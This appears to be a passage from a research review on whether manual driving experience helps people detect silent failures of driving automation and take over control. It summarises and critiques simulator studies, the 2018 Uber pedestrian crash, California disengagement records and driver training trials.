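Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested both conditions themselves instead of relying on borrowed data. Participants followed another vehicle using either ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, or adaptive cruise control, which failed without warning to brake for the vehicle ahead. They braked later when the adaptive system failed than when they used ordinary cruise control. In both conditions, they braked sooner if the vehicle ahead slowed harder.

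The researchers explained these times with a model much like the one Wickens and Kessel had used for the cursor. As a driver closes on a vehicle, its image grows, an effect called looming. The rate of growth divided by the size of the image is roughly the closing speed divided by the distance, and the driver compares this with the looming they expected. The difference, ε, builds up as evidence *A*:

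d*A*/d*t* = *k*ε − *m* + noise

The driver brakes when *A* reaches 1. The gain, *k*, sets how strongly the driver responds to unexpected looming, and *m* stands for all other evidence for or against braking. The researchers initially set *k* to 2.7 and *m* to zero, and these values fitted the five manual experiments fairly well.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, 69 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 3.5 m/s². If the following driver expected no looming and we ignore the noise, *A* equals *k* times the natural logarithm of the original gap divided by the current one. With *k* at 2.7, the driver brakes after 3.5 seconds, when the gap has shrunk to 48 metres. At their closing speed at that moment, the vehicles are 3.9 seconds from a collision.

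People brake later when adaptive cruise control fails, and there are two possible explanations. Watching the system may make them less alert, which lowers *k*. If *k* falls to 1.1, the driver in the example waits 4.9 seconds, until the gap is 28 metres and a collision is 1.6 seconds away. Alternatively, *k* may stay the same, but drivers know that even a working system lets the gap close a little before it brakes, so they treat some of the looming as normal and count only the excess as evidence.

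Real drivers braked sooner than either version of the model predicted, so the researchers had to refit it. Both versions then matched braking times with adaptive cruise control well, but the one based on expectations could predict the average times using settings fitted to ordinary cruise control. This is some evidence for the expectations explanation, but it doesn't rule out reduced alertness, and both could happen together.

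The difference between the two versions matters for failure detection because a less alert driver brakes in response to a vehicle getting close, as they would in any car, and may not know that the automation has failed. A driver who expects the system to brake is comparing the car's behavior with how it should behave.

Manual driving experience might make people more sensitive to looming, but they don't learn from it how late a particular cruise control system normally brakes. Cautious drivers who judge the system by their own habits will expect it to brake earlier than it does, so they will catch failures quickly but also take over when the system is working properly. The model has no term for driving experience. Fitting it separately to novice and experienced drivers could help show whether a group that responded faster was more sensitive to looming or just expected earlier braking.

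Experience with the automation is separate from manual driving experience. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared users of adaptive cruise control with non-users when the system failed, and found that using it had changed people's behaviour for the worse in that situation. How users reacted depended on their understanding of the system but not on how much they trusted it. So for a driver with twenty years of manual practice and two years of adaptive cruise control, the two kinds of experience may have opposite effects on how they respond to a failure.

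### Skill and an undemanding task

If automation delays people's responses by making the task too easy, skilled drivers might be delayed less, or they might be delayed more because driving was already easy for them. Young and Stanton examined this question in *What's skill got to do with it?*, another chapter of the book. In a larger experiment, they tested drivers of four skill levels with four levels of automation: manual driving, adaptive cruise control, automated steering, and both systems together.

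He and Donmez (2019), in *The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles*, list the four groups. Novices had never driven, learners had a learner's licence, experts had held a full licence for more than a year, and advanced drivers had passed an advanced course. All participants also did a side task whenever they had attention to spare, so better scores on it implied a lighter driving workload.

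Driving skill made little difference to reported workload, but it did affect performance on the side task. When adaptive cruise control took over the speed, people who had never driven improved on the side task more than the other groups did. This fits Young and Stanton's earlier suggestion that holding a steady speed is already automatic for licensed drivers, so that handing it over frees very little attention.

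Young and Stanton also recorded eye movements to estimate how much attention people had available. One way to do this is to count correct answers per second spent looking at the side task. With few exceptions, available attention rose and fell with workload at every skill level.

That casts doubt on the idea that experience protects a Level 2 driver from the effects of an easy task. Workload can drop steeply with automation. De Winter and colleagues report ratings from two of Young and Stanton's other simulator studies, in which workload on a scale from 0 to 100 percent was 57 percent for manual driving, 44 with adaptive cruise control, 41 with automated steering, and 12 with both. But the experiment on skill measured attention and workload and did not test whether people noticed a failure. Experienced drivers might still use their reduced attention better than novices.

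### Seeing trouble in the traffic ahead

There is some evidence that manual driving experience helps people detect failures in automated vehicles. He, DeGuzman and Donmez tested 16 experienced and 16 novice drivers in a simulated Level 2 car in *Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*. The experienced drivers had held a full licence for 16 years on average, and each had driven over 20,000 km in the past year. The novices had held theirs for about 14 months on average and had driven less than 10,000 km in the past year. Twenty-six of the 32 had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, so most of the experienced group had gained their experience through manual driving.

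Each person did four drives of about five minutes, and near the end of each one the traffic gave clues that something was about to happen. In one drive, the participant's car was in the left lane of a motorway, approaching a lorry in the right lane with a car behind it. The lorry slowed and the car closed up behind it. About 11 seconds later, the car signalled and pulled out in front of the participant. An attentive driver could have predicted this before the car signalled. The other drives involved a slow tractor on a bend, an overtaking driver who had to cut in to avoid an oncoming lorry, and a stranded lorry with police cars behind it.

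Raters who didn't know which drivers were experienced looked for two kinds of anticipation. A driver could act before the event became unmistakable, such as by braking, or prepare to act, such as by moving a foot to the brake or holding a finger over the button that switches the automation off. The raters counted either kind only if the driver had looked at the clues at least once.

People anticipated the event in 38 of the 128 drives, acting in 25 and preparing to act in 13. The odds of anticipating it were 2.9 times as high for experienced drivers as for novices (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 7.3). This corresponds to roughly 40 percent of drives for experienced drivers and 20 percent for novices.

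However, when He and colleagues counted only actions, they found no reliable difference between experienced and novice drivers. Much of the advantage therefore came from preparations, and seven of the 13 preparations were hand movements by experienced drivers. Preparing is useful because a driver whose finger is on the button can take over sooner, but it's a smaller achievement than the overall figure might suggest.

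It isn't clear that the experienced drivers looked at the clues more than the novices did, which is surprising because they do in manual driving. He and colleagues suggest that novices normally need much of their attention for steering, and that automation frees them to look around. On this view, both groups saw much the same things, but experienced drivers understood them better. However, the groups may have differed in what they saw. Experienced drivers spent 8 percentage points more of their time looking at the clues, with a confidence interval from 1 point less to 16 points more, so the real difference could be as large as 10 points.

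Experienced drivers may also have been quicker to prepare because they were warier. They reported being a full point less complacent, on a five-point scale, about everyday automated devices such as cash machines. Either wariness or perceptiveness could lead a driver to put a foot over the brake when a lorry slows down, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why anticipation isn't failure detection

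The automation in this experiment could handle all four events, so the experiment did not measure failure detection. All 25 early actions would be false alarms if we treated them as reports that the car had failed, but that would be unfair to the drivers, who had experienced a cruise control failure in a practice drive and could not have known that the automation would work this time.

To detect a failure, a driver who notices the car closing up behind the lorry must also realise that their own car should be slowing by now and isn't. A driver who expects the other car to pull out could detect the failure sooner, because they are already watching for their own car's response. But they could also assume that the automation will deal with it, and react no sooner than a driver who hadn't anticipated it.

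He and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study, by Merat and Jamson in 2009, in which automation seemed to have this second effect. When a traffic light ahead changed from amber to red, manual drivers braked before the vehicle in front did. Drivers of automated cars braked only after it, perhaps because they had missed the light, or because they had seen it and left the braking to the car.

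Anticipation doesn't help when there are no clues in the traffic. If a steering motor fails on an empty road, the only sign is what the car does next. An experienced driver might well notice that sooner than a novice, but none of the four drives tested this.

### Looking away from the road

Half of the drivers in each group had a distracting task on a touchscreen beside the steering wheel. They scrolled through ten similar phrases to find the one with a particular word in the right place, much like searching for a song. They could do this whenever they liked and earn money for correct answers.

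The task cut the odds of anticipating an event by about two-thirds. People doing the task first looked at the clues 2.7 seconds later on average, and a car at the experiment's motorway speed travels 72 metres in that time.

He and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect of distraction on anticipation (p = .38). But each combination of experience and task had only eight drivers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The drivers' eye movements gave a hint of such a difference. After the clues appeared, experienced drivers cut their rate of touchscreen glances of more than two seconds by 47 percent, while novices showed no reliable change. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

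He and Donmez had already reported how the 16 people who had this task used the touchscreen, and compared them with another 16 who had the same task while driving manually. So the two papers aren't independent evidence about experience in automated cars.

In manual driving, novices and experienced drivers tapped the screen at about the same rate. With automation, novices tapped it 58 percent more often than experienced drivers (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 133 percent). Across both kinds of driving, experienced drivers glanced at the screen more often but more briefly than novices. Their rate of long glances was 62 percent lower, but both groups spent a similar share of their time looking at the screen.

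Shorter glances could help with a silent failure even if the driver has no special knowledge of failures. Suppose two drivers each spend 40 percent of the time looking at a screen, one in one-second glances and the other in three-second glances. A fault is equally likely to begin while either is looking away, but the first driver will then look back at the road after half a second on average and one second at most. The second will take 1.5 seconds on average and up to three.

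Experience could plausibly help in this way, but He and Donmez didn't measure driving performance. They also point out that their experienced drivers were older, and people in their late thirties may find a touchscreen less tempting than 21-year-olds do. They tested the manual group about four months before the automated group and didn't assign people to the groups at random, so other differences could have affected the comparison between manual and automated driving.

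In a later experiment from the same laboratory, He, Kanaan and Donmez (2021) gave drivers of an automated car a display showing the traffic around them. They report that experienced drivers took more long glances at the distracting task than novices, yet kept a safer distance from other vehicles. This suggests that experienced drivers don't always keep their eyes on the road more than novices do. Perhaps the display let them judge when it was safe to look away.

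### Failures that are easy or hard to see

Whether drivers respond at all depends heavily on what they can see. In the first of the two experiments by de Winter and colleagues, a pedestrian or a dog started walking towards the road when the car was seven seconds away, and would be hit unless the driver braked or swerved. In the highly automated condition, the automation switched off at this point without warning, and people responded quickly.

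The same people often did nothing when the automation switched off before a red light. At 11 km/h, they had about four to six and a half seconds before the car reached the junction, so a shortage of time doesn't explain this very well. The car had just slowed down for the light, as it did when it was working properly, and only the last part of the slowing was missing. There was little sign of the failure until the car rolled into the junction, and at that speed the situation may not have seemed urgent.

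De Winter and colleagues compared levels of automation, not experience, but their results suggest that the best test for a difference between novices and experienced drivers is a failure that about half of people catch. If almost everyone brakes for the pedestrian, experienced drivers can't do much better than novices, except by braking a little sooner. A failure that almost everyone misses is no more informative. In a 2008 study by Flemisch and others, which de Winter's team describe, the automation failed just before a bend while people were busy with a display in the car. Every participant left the road, so adding more experienced drivers would probably have told us very little.

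Experience may help drivers detect failures caused by system limits, because these often come with clues that a driver can learn to use. DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez compared system limits with malfunctions in 2020. According to He and colleagues, drivers in that study looked at the road more when there were breaks in the lane markings, which could make the lane keeping fail. They evidently understood that the system relied on the markings. A malfunction on a clearly marked road would not come with this clue.

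Experienced drivers know more about roads, but that may not make them better at recognizing system limits. Manual driving teaches people what is hard for a human driver, which often differs from what is hard for a camera. Someone who has driven for twenty years can follow a road with worn markings almost without thinking, so they may not see the markings as a warning. A stationary vehicle is easy to see in daylight, yet He and colleagues had to warn their participants that the cruise control doesn't respond to stationary objects. Heavy traffic or a sharp bend would put an experienced driver on guard in any car. For limits that involve nothing a human driver finds hard, a few minutes reading the car's manual might help more than years of driving.

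Designers can also supply knowledge that novices lack. Hopkins tested a display that continuously showed how reliable the automation was. In failures with external clues, drivers seemed to take over sooner and more smoothly with this display than with a single alert six seconds beforehand. If a display can warn a novice about problematic markings ahead, any advantage experienced drivers have in spotting such problems should shrink.

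### Which failures show an advantage

In these studies, experience helped most clearly in preparing for trouble in traffic, in drives where the automation didn't fail. Young and Stanton's braking experiment is the closest to a direct test of failures, and it provides no clear evidence that skilled drivers avoided the delay. The experiments with pedestrians, red lights and broken lane markings didn't compare novices with experienced drivers. None of the studies compared the two groups on a steering fault, the failure most like the one in the cursor experiment.

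A better experiment could start from the four drives that He and colleagues designed. In some, the car would brake as usual, and in others it would fail to brake and give no warning. If experienced drivers took over sooner when the car failed, without taking over more often when it was working, they would be better at detecting the failure rather than just warier. Adding a steering fault on an empty road would show whether the advantage depended on reading the traffic.

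The experiment would have to be fairly large because each driver provides only one good observation of a silent failure. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues note that a person can be truly surprised only by the first critical event. If 80 percent of experienced drivers and 60 percent of novices detected the failure, researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 16 in each group, they would probably not find one.

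## Experienced and novice drivers after a takeover request

Takeover requests are easier to study than silent failures, partly because the same driver can be usefully tested more than once. *Once a driver, always a driver* (De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that by 2021 researchers had published more than 200 studies of how drivers take back control.

In these studies, the car alerts the driver to the problem, and the driver then has to look up, assess the traffic and regain control. Someone who would never have noticed the problem alone can still do well, so the studies don't test whether people can detect a failure unaided.

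Once drivers notice a silent failure, they have to do the same things as after a takeover request, so takeover studies can help show how much of experienced drivers' advantage comes after detection. Suppose experienced drivers brake 4 seconds after a silent failure and novices brake after 5. If a takeover request at the same moment cuts these times to 2 and 2.5 seconds, about half of the one-second advantage comes after detection. This estimate is rough because an alert also signals urgency.

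A takeover request also may not cover every hazard. It may warn of an obstacle ahead but not of a motorcycle coming up on the left, and noticing the motorcycle is closer to what a Level 2 driver has to do.

### Steadier, but not quicker

*Are novice drivers competent to take over control* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. The researchers describe it as the first study of how manual driving experience affects takeover performance at that level. Drivers had either five or seven seconds to take over (the time budget). The researchers also tested the effect of a visual search task that took drivers' eyes off the road.

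Novices' evasive manoeuvres were considerably less stable than those of experienced drivers, mainly in speed control rather than steering. De Winter and colleagues add that the experienced drivers braked less hard. The groups did not differ reliably in how soon they switched off the automation, how soon they took over, or their minimum time to collision.

Chen and colleagues concluded that a lack of manual driving experience does not increase the risk of hitting something ahead, but their study was too small to support that conclusion. With 24 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 40% of the time, so novices could well have come somewhat closer to a collision without the study detecting it.

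The search task removed the experienced drivers' advantage by making their takeovers less stable. It had no such effect on novices, perhaps because they were already so unsteady that it could hardly make them worse. Alternatively, experienced drivers may brake smoothly because they have been following the traffic and can see how much braking they need. They would then lose the advantage at Level 3 whenever they looked away, as Level 3 allows, but keep it at Level 2 as long as they watched the road.

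### Noticing what the alert leaves out

Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness* that most takeover studies judge success by stability or reaction time. In *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* (2016), the same researchers measured whether drivers anticipated latent hazards, which are hazards that have not yet appeared, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked lorry.

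In one study, middle-aged drivers either drove manually throughout or used automation and received an alert 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before the hazard. In an earlier study, younger drivers who had been busy with another task needed at least 8 seconds to become as aware of the situation as people who had been driving all along. The middle-aged drivers reached that level of awareness faster and anticipated more hazards overall.

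Knowing more about hazards and understanding the traffic situation more quickly after an alert are separate advantages. Suppose, for illustration, that younger drivers anticipate 60 percent of hazards in manual driving and 40 percent four seconds after an alert, while middle-aged drivers anticipate 80 and 75 percent. The middle-aged drivers' 20-point lead in manual driving comes from ordinary hazard knowledge. After the alert their lead is 35 points, and the extra 15 come from understanding the traffic situation more quickly.

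Despite their paper's title, Wright and colleagues compared age groups, and their younger group came from the earlier study. Middle-aged people have usually driven more, but they may also be more cautious. The study therefore gives some evidence that experience helps people understand a scene after an alert, but it can't show that driving practice is the cause.

*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) recorded age and driving experience separately for 113 drivers. They were 20 to 60 years old, had held a licence for at least two years and drove at least 2,000 km a year. Each faced one critical takeover in a simulator. They read a text for about six minutes while their car followed another at 110 km/h. The car in front then pulled out, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead.

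Two faster cars were coming up in the left lane. The reading task stopped two seconds before the takeover request, and the first car entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the request, so drivers had about five seconds to notice it. Fifty drivers crashed, mostly into this car rather than the obstacle that had prompted the request. Afterwards, all the drivers marked on a picture which vehicles they had seen and how fast each was going. Those who had avoided a crash did this better (p = .04).

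The researchers then tested which combination of measures, out of 15, best predicted success. The 15 included age, years since passing the driving test, annual mileage, and tests of memory, attention and coordination. The best combination had five measures, including annual mileage but not age or years since the driving test. Driving an extra 17,600 km a year was associated with about 24 percent better odds of success, which would raise an average driver's chance from 56 to 61 percent. Spatial memory and hand-eye coordination were stronger predictors than mileage.

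I wouldn't put much weight on the mileage result. On its own, mileage did not reliably distinguish the drivers who crashed from those who didn't. The model classified 71 percent of drivers correctly, but predicting success for everyone would have been right for 56 percent. Schnebelen and colleagues also chose the model from 32,767 possible combinations, so some of its accuracy is probably due to chance. They checked it by shuffling the data 10,000 times, but apparently did not repeat the search for the best combination each time.

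If the result holds up, recent practice may matter more than years with a licence, which would fit Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use. But everyone in the study had been driving for at least two years, so the result provides little evidence about newly licensed drivers.

### Driving style carries over

In a 2024 study, de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology examined whether the way people drive manually predicts what they do after a takeover request. The participants were 38 Porsche employees, none over 40 and half 20 or younger. They drove manually in a moving simulator, following and overtaking other vehicles on a motorway, following a car on a single-lane road, and going round a circuit with bends and narrow stretches.

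Later, usually on another day, the drivers watched a television comedy while the car drove itself at 130 km/h. The car issued six takeover requests, each 5, 7 or 20 seconds before it would reach roadworks in its lane.

The table gives some of the rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1. The last column gives the estimated correlation among people with equal driving experience.

| Manual driving | After the request | Correlation | With experience removed |
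|---|---|---|---|
| Longer following distance | Lowest speed | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| Longer following distance | Minimum time to collision | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Longer lane changes | Longer lane changes | 0.66 | 0.48 |

People who kept a long gap in manual driving tended to brake more after the takeover request and to leave a larger margin before the roadworks. Experienced drivers changed lanes more gradually both in manual driving and after a request, so experience explains part of the link between the two kinds of lane change, but it explains little of the other links. These figures are imprecise because there were fewer than 40 people. The correlation estimated at 0.43, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

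Following distance mostly reflects a driver's style rather than their skill. This makes Chen and colleagues' finding about collision margins harder to interpret, because two groups can have similar margins for different reasons. An experienced driver who sees that there is plenty of time may wait before changing lanes, and end up with a smaller margin than a nervous novice who swerves at once.

How soon people first moved the steering wheel was largely unrelated to the other measures. De Winter's team regard this response as largely reflexive, and note that individual reaction times are unreliable. Novices and experienced drivers who start steering equally quickly may therefore still differ in how quickly they understand why they need to.

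The researchers argue that takeover behaviour is essentially manual driving. If they are right, it isn't surprising that manual habits and experience affect what people do after a request. But this doesn't mean that the same habits and experience help beforehand, while the person is only watching.

### When there is no steering wheel

Habits from ordinary driving could also interfere with takeovers. He, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied anticipation, examined this in *Influence of conventional driving habits on takeover performance in joystick-controlled autonomous vehicles*. They used a real Dongfeng van that people control with a joystick and buttons. It travelled round a university campus at less than 10 km/h. None of the 89 participants had used automated driving before, and all practised with the joystick first.

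The new licence-holders had passed their test within the past three months and had driven less than 3,000 km. The experienced drivers had passed more than two years earlier and had driven over 10,000 km.

In the passive takeover, the experimenters gave a command. The participant pressed the brake button, brought the van to a stop, selected Drive, moved forward until the van was steady, selected Neutral and handed control back. These are the average times in seconds:

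| | No licence | New licence | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 33 | 28 |
| Average age | 19.9 | 20.1 | 22.8 |
| Command to first action | 1.53 | 1.60 | 2.23 |
| First action to standstill | 0.97 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Standstill to Drive | 2.70 | 4.63 | 3.64 |
| Drive to Neutral | 2.58 | 3.34 | 2.80 |
| Neutral to automated driving | 0.66 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Total | 8.44 | 12.22 | 11.09 |

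He and colleagues concluded that steering-wheel habits interfere with passive takeovers. The experienced drivers took longest to react and felt least accustomed to the joystick, rating it 9.7 on a scale where 10 was worst, while people without a licence rated it 3.6. If habit were the whole explanation, however, the most experienced drivers should also have been slowest overall, but the new licence-holders were.

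The researchers suggest that new drivers hesitated because they lacked confidence, and that habits interfere most at the start of an unfamiliar task. The results from the early stages fit the suggestion about habits, but the groups also differed significantly in the last stage (p = .001).

The biggest delay was in selecting Drive, which required pressing a button, not steering. Familiarity with games controllers might help more with this than a lack of steering-wheel habits. A slower response was not necessarily worse, because there was no hazard. Assuming the van was travelling at 10 km/h, people without a licence decelerated at nearly 3 m/s² on average, while experienced drivers stopped more gently, at about 2 m/s².

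The active takeover was closer to monitoring because participants had to decide without a command when to take control and stop before a red plastic barrier in the road. On average, experienced drivers stopped 5.3 metres short of the barrier, new licence-holders 4.2 metres and people without a licence 3.9 metres. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .064), and the groups did not differ reliably in how hard they braked (p = .26).

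The 1.4-metre difference between the experienced drivers and those without a licence amounts to about half a second at 10 km/h. Experience may have helped a little, and there is no sign that it made people slower to step in. But participants presumably knew that they had to stop, and a metre-high red barrier is easy to notice at such a low speed.

The active result is compatible with people keeping their sense of when a vehicle should be stopping even when its controls change. The passive result suggests that new controls can slow licensed drivers down, but it doesn't establish that habit is the reason. Neither task required participants to detect a failure.

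### Experience, age and familiarity with automation

To learn what manual driving contributes, researchers have to separate it from age and from familiarity with automation.

The effect of age on takeover time is unclear. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports that older people generally take longer to take over. But a meta-analysis of 129 studies found no clear effect of age, according to *The effect of a startle-based warning, age, sex, and secondary task*. Some of those studies did not separate teenagers from young adults, so the meta-analysis doesn't show how much age matters in comparisons with novices, many of whom are teenagers.

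Muslim, Itoh and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance*, separated familiarity with automation from driving experience, but did not separate driving experience from age. Their younger participants were under 45 and had driven for up to 24 years, while their older participants were over 45 and had driven for more than 25 years. Half of each group had used automated driving in the previous three months.

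The 40 drivers approached a traffic jam in a simulator with four versions of the automation, only one of which asked them to take over. Both the combined age-and-experience factor and recent practice with automation had significant effects on reaction time. But the smallest subgroups had only five people each, and the differences between them were not all in the same direction. Average reaction times ranged from 4.7 to 10.8 seconds, but the situation wasn't urgent, so drivers may have been slow because they saw no need to hurry.

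The joystick study comes closest to controlling for all three. Its groups differed in average age by only three years, and none of the participants had used automated driving. However, participants were not randomly assigned to the groups. The van also had no steering wheel, so the study can't show what the same people would do in an ordinary car.

The other studies leave at least one factor uncontrolled. Schnebelen and colleagues recorded age and driving experience separately, but none of their 15 measures covered familiarity with automation. The Delft team capped the age of their participants, but when half of a group is 20 or younger, the older members will nearly always have more driving experience. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024), a simulator study of drivers who resumed driving after texting, acknowledges that it did not consider driving experience.

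Studies that use an ordinary steering wheel can also match participants on age. *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors*, a study of near-collisions with and without a warning, recruited experienced drivers with an average age of about 23.5 and unlicensed people with an average age of about 25. A takeover study could do the same and also record how much each person had used automation. Ideally, it would also include tests in a real car, because takeover times there can differ substantially from those in simulators (*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, 2025).

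Researchers sometimes use "experience" to mean both experience of driving and experience of using automation. Schnebelen and colleagues write that drivers with either kind of experience, whether of driving or of driver assistance systems, have consistently taken over better than novices. But Chen and colleagues found that experienced drivers lost their advantage when their eyes were off the road. Combining the two kinds of experience may also hide a difference between them. According to the review of prediction methods, people with less experience of automated driving take longer to take over, while Chen and colleagues found no reliable effect of driving experience on takeover time.

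Separating driving experience from experience with automation matters even more for silent failures. Practice with automation seems to help people respond faster to a takeover request, but in the 2015 study by Bianchi Piccinini and others, drivers who used adaptive cruise control responded worse than non-users when it failed. If the experienced drivers in a comparison have also used more automation than the novices, driving experience could appear to help after a takeover request and to do harm in a silent failure, even if it had no effect on either.

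## Road records, training trials and licence rules

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The 44-year-old woman supervising the car was already driving ten years earlier, according to her traffic record, and had completed the same test route 73 times with the automation on. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes that licensing, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

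### Experience without attention

The car was a Level 4 prototype, but it still needed constant watching, so the operator's job was much like a Level 2 driver's. In-car video shows that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

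The automation detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each change erased the record of her earlier positions, so the automation never predicted her path. The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

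Even an attentive driver might have missed the pedestrian at first, because the car was coming out of a bend. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB calculated that hard braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Driving experience could have helped, since a driver who is good at spotting pedestrians at night needs less of that time to react. But experience could do very little for someone who looked up one second before the impact. If she had braked as hard as possible half a second after looking up, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 50 km/h.

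Experience might also teach a supervisor when to look up. This operator knew the road, and she and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Their three-week training had included motorised pedestrian dummies on a closed course. But she had also completed 73 runs, and had presumably learned from them that the car usually coped. The NTSB attributed her distraction to complacency, and noted that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

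Uber required recruits to have one to three years of driving experience, depending on their age, and banned phones at the wheel. In the eleven months to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, although it seldom checked the videos.

We can't infer from one crash how much driving experience helps supervisors in general. The investigators asked whether inexperience had contributed, and this operator had no obvious lack of experience. We would also need to know how often experienced supervisors looked up in time to prevent a crash, but those occasions don't lead to crash investigations.

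### What California's test drivers recorded

California requires companies to report disengagements, in which control passes from the automation to the test driver. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* describes a database of 5,326 entries from 11 companies, covering September 2014 to January 2017.

In the early years, companies also had to report how long the driver took to assume control. In *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, Dixit and colleagues (2016) found that drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds in 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 seconds in 487 at Mercedes-Benz. These times are much shorter than the 7 to 16 seconds that pilots took to notice a silent autopilot failure.

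But California measured reaction time from the moment the car alerted the driver, so the figures leave out the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. A driver who spotted a problem and took over before any alert had no reaction time under this definition. The records therefore cover quick takeovers by people whose job was to be ready for them, and exclude the cases most useful for studying failure detection.

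The averages also include some slow responses. At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds, which is larger than the average. Response times can't be negative, so some must have been much longer than the average.

Dinges and Durisek (2019), in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time*, compared the reaction times reported for 2015 to 2017 with those of people driving manually. Rossi, Gastaldi and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative simulator study of reaction times to yellow traffic light*, cite Dinges and Durisek's result as a delay of 1.22 seconds in automated cars. I find this hard to reconcile with the averages from Google and Mercedes-Benz. If test drivers took 0.84 seconds, a 1.22-second delay would mean that people driving manually responded before the hazard appeared. The two analyses cover different periods, so they don't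 strictly contradict each other, but 1.22 seconds is not a safe estimate of how much automation slows a driver's reactions.

Even accurate times wouldn't isolate the effect of experience. Companies choose and train their test drivers, so there are few novices to compare them with. A company with very experienced drivers may also test on the busiest streets, where its drivers have to take over more often regardless of their skill. If a driver misses a failure that does no harm, nobody may know about it, so researchers can't calculate a hit rate. Some takeovers will also have been unnecessary, and researchers can't separate these false alarms from the hits without reconstructing what the car would have done.

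The records do show how rarely a supervisor may have to act. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports that Waymo's cars drove 1.45 million miles in California in 2019 with 110 disengagements, or one every 13,182 miles. Sixty-one of them involved perception problems, such as failing to detect an object correctly. If I assume an average speed of 30 mph, a test driver would go about 440 hours between disengagements, or eleven 40-hour weeks.

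### Teaching drivers what the car cannot do

A short course might prepare people for such rare events even if years of driving don't. Ebadi and Roberts (2020) tested one in *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, randomly assigning 36 licensed drivers in Massachusetts to three kinds of training.

The computer course showed 14 driving scenes, each as a series of seven two-second snapshots, and trainees clicked a button when they thought they should take over. Half of the scenes showed situations beyond the limits of a typical Level 2 system, such as worn lane markings or a cyclist crossing ahead. Trainees who missed one of these got an explanation and another try.

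A second group read the parts of a real owner's manual that covered the same limits, then took a multiple-choice test on them. A placebo group learned about unrelated features, such as parking sensors. Everyone then drove a simulated Level 2 car through ten scenes, seven of which required them to take over.

| Training | Average driving experience | Took over in time |
|---|---|---|
| Computer course | 4.3 years | 92% |
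| Owner's manual | 4.7 years | 27% |
| Placebo | 4.8 years | 24% |

The placebo group is the most informative about manual driving experience. Its members had driven for nearly five years on average, yet took over in only about a quarter of the scenes that required it. They may well have seen the cyclist and expected the car to handle the situation. If so, they had the hazard knowledge that driving teaches but didn't know the limits of this kind of automation. Reading the manual barely helped, even though people had time to read it and knew they would be tested.

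Ebadi and Roberts don't mention any alert in the test drives, so drivers apparently had to decide when to take over. Of the training trials here, this one comes closest to measuring unaided detection. But it only tested system limits that drivers could see coming, and most of the test scenes were of types the course had covered. A trainee could do well by learning to take over at every construction zone, without noticing how the car was behaving. The trial didn't include a malfunction on a clear road, where that kind of rule wouldn't help.

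Nobody who took the course intervened in the three scenes that didn't call for it, which suggests that the course hadn't made them too quick to take over. However, those scenes contained no hazards. A better test would include a hazard that the automation can handle, such as a car ahead braking gently. The percentages also imply that the group had 12 people, which gives only 36 chances to intervene needlessly. No false alarms in 36 chances is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent.

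The researchers also asked people to rate their own awareness of each situation, and the trained group scored highest. I would give this less weight than the takeover result, because the researchers appear to have treated 252 ratings from 36 people as independent, and the report is inconsistent about whether the manual and placebo groups differed. The takeover analysis allowed for repeated measurements, and its main result is too large for these problems to matter much.

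### Practising the takeover

Ebadi and Roberts taught people when to take over. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also taught people how to take over, using a simulated Level 3 car. The 48 participants had held a licence for less than a year and had never used driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

One group of 16 received only basic instructions. A second group also learned about the system's limits, distraction and the driver's legal responsibilities, partly through accounts of real crashes. The third group received all of this training, then practised taking over by looking around, switching off the automation, and choosing whether to brake, change lanes or accelerate. They repeated the exercise four times and got feedback after each attempt.

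In the test, people did mental arithmetic or a memory task on a screen until a voice told them to take over, six or ten seconds before the car reached roadworks or thick fog. Both fuller courses cut reaction times by about 0.8 seconds compared with basic instructions. Takeover practice didn't make people faster than the lessons alone, but only the group that practised kept closer to the centre of the lane than the group with basic instructions, by 11 cm on average. Similarly, experienced drivers were steadier than novices after a takeover request but no quicker.

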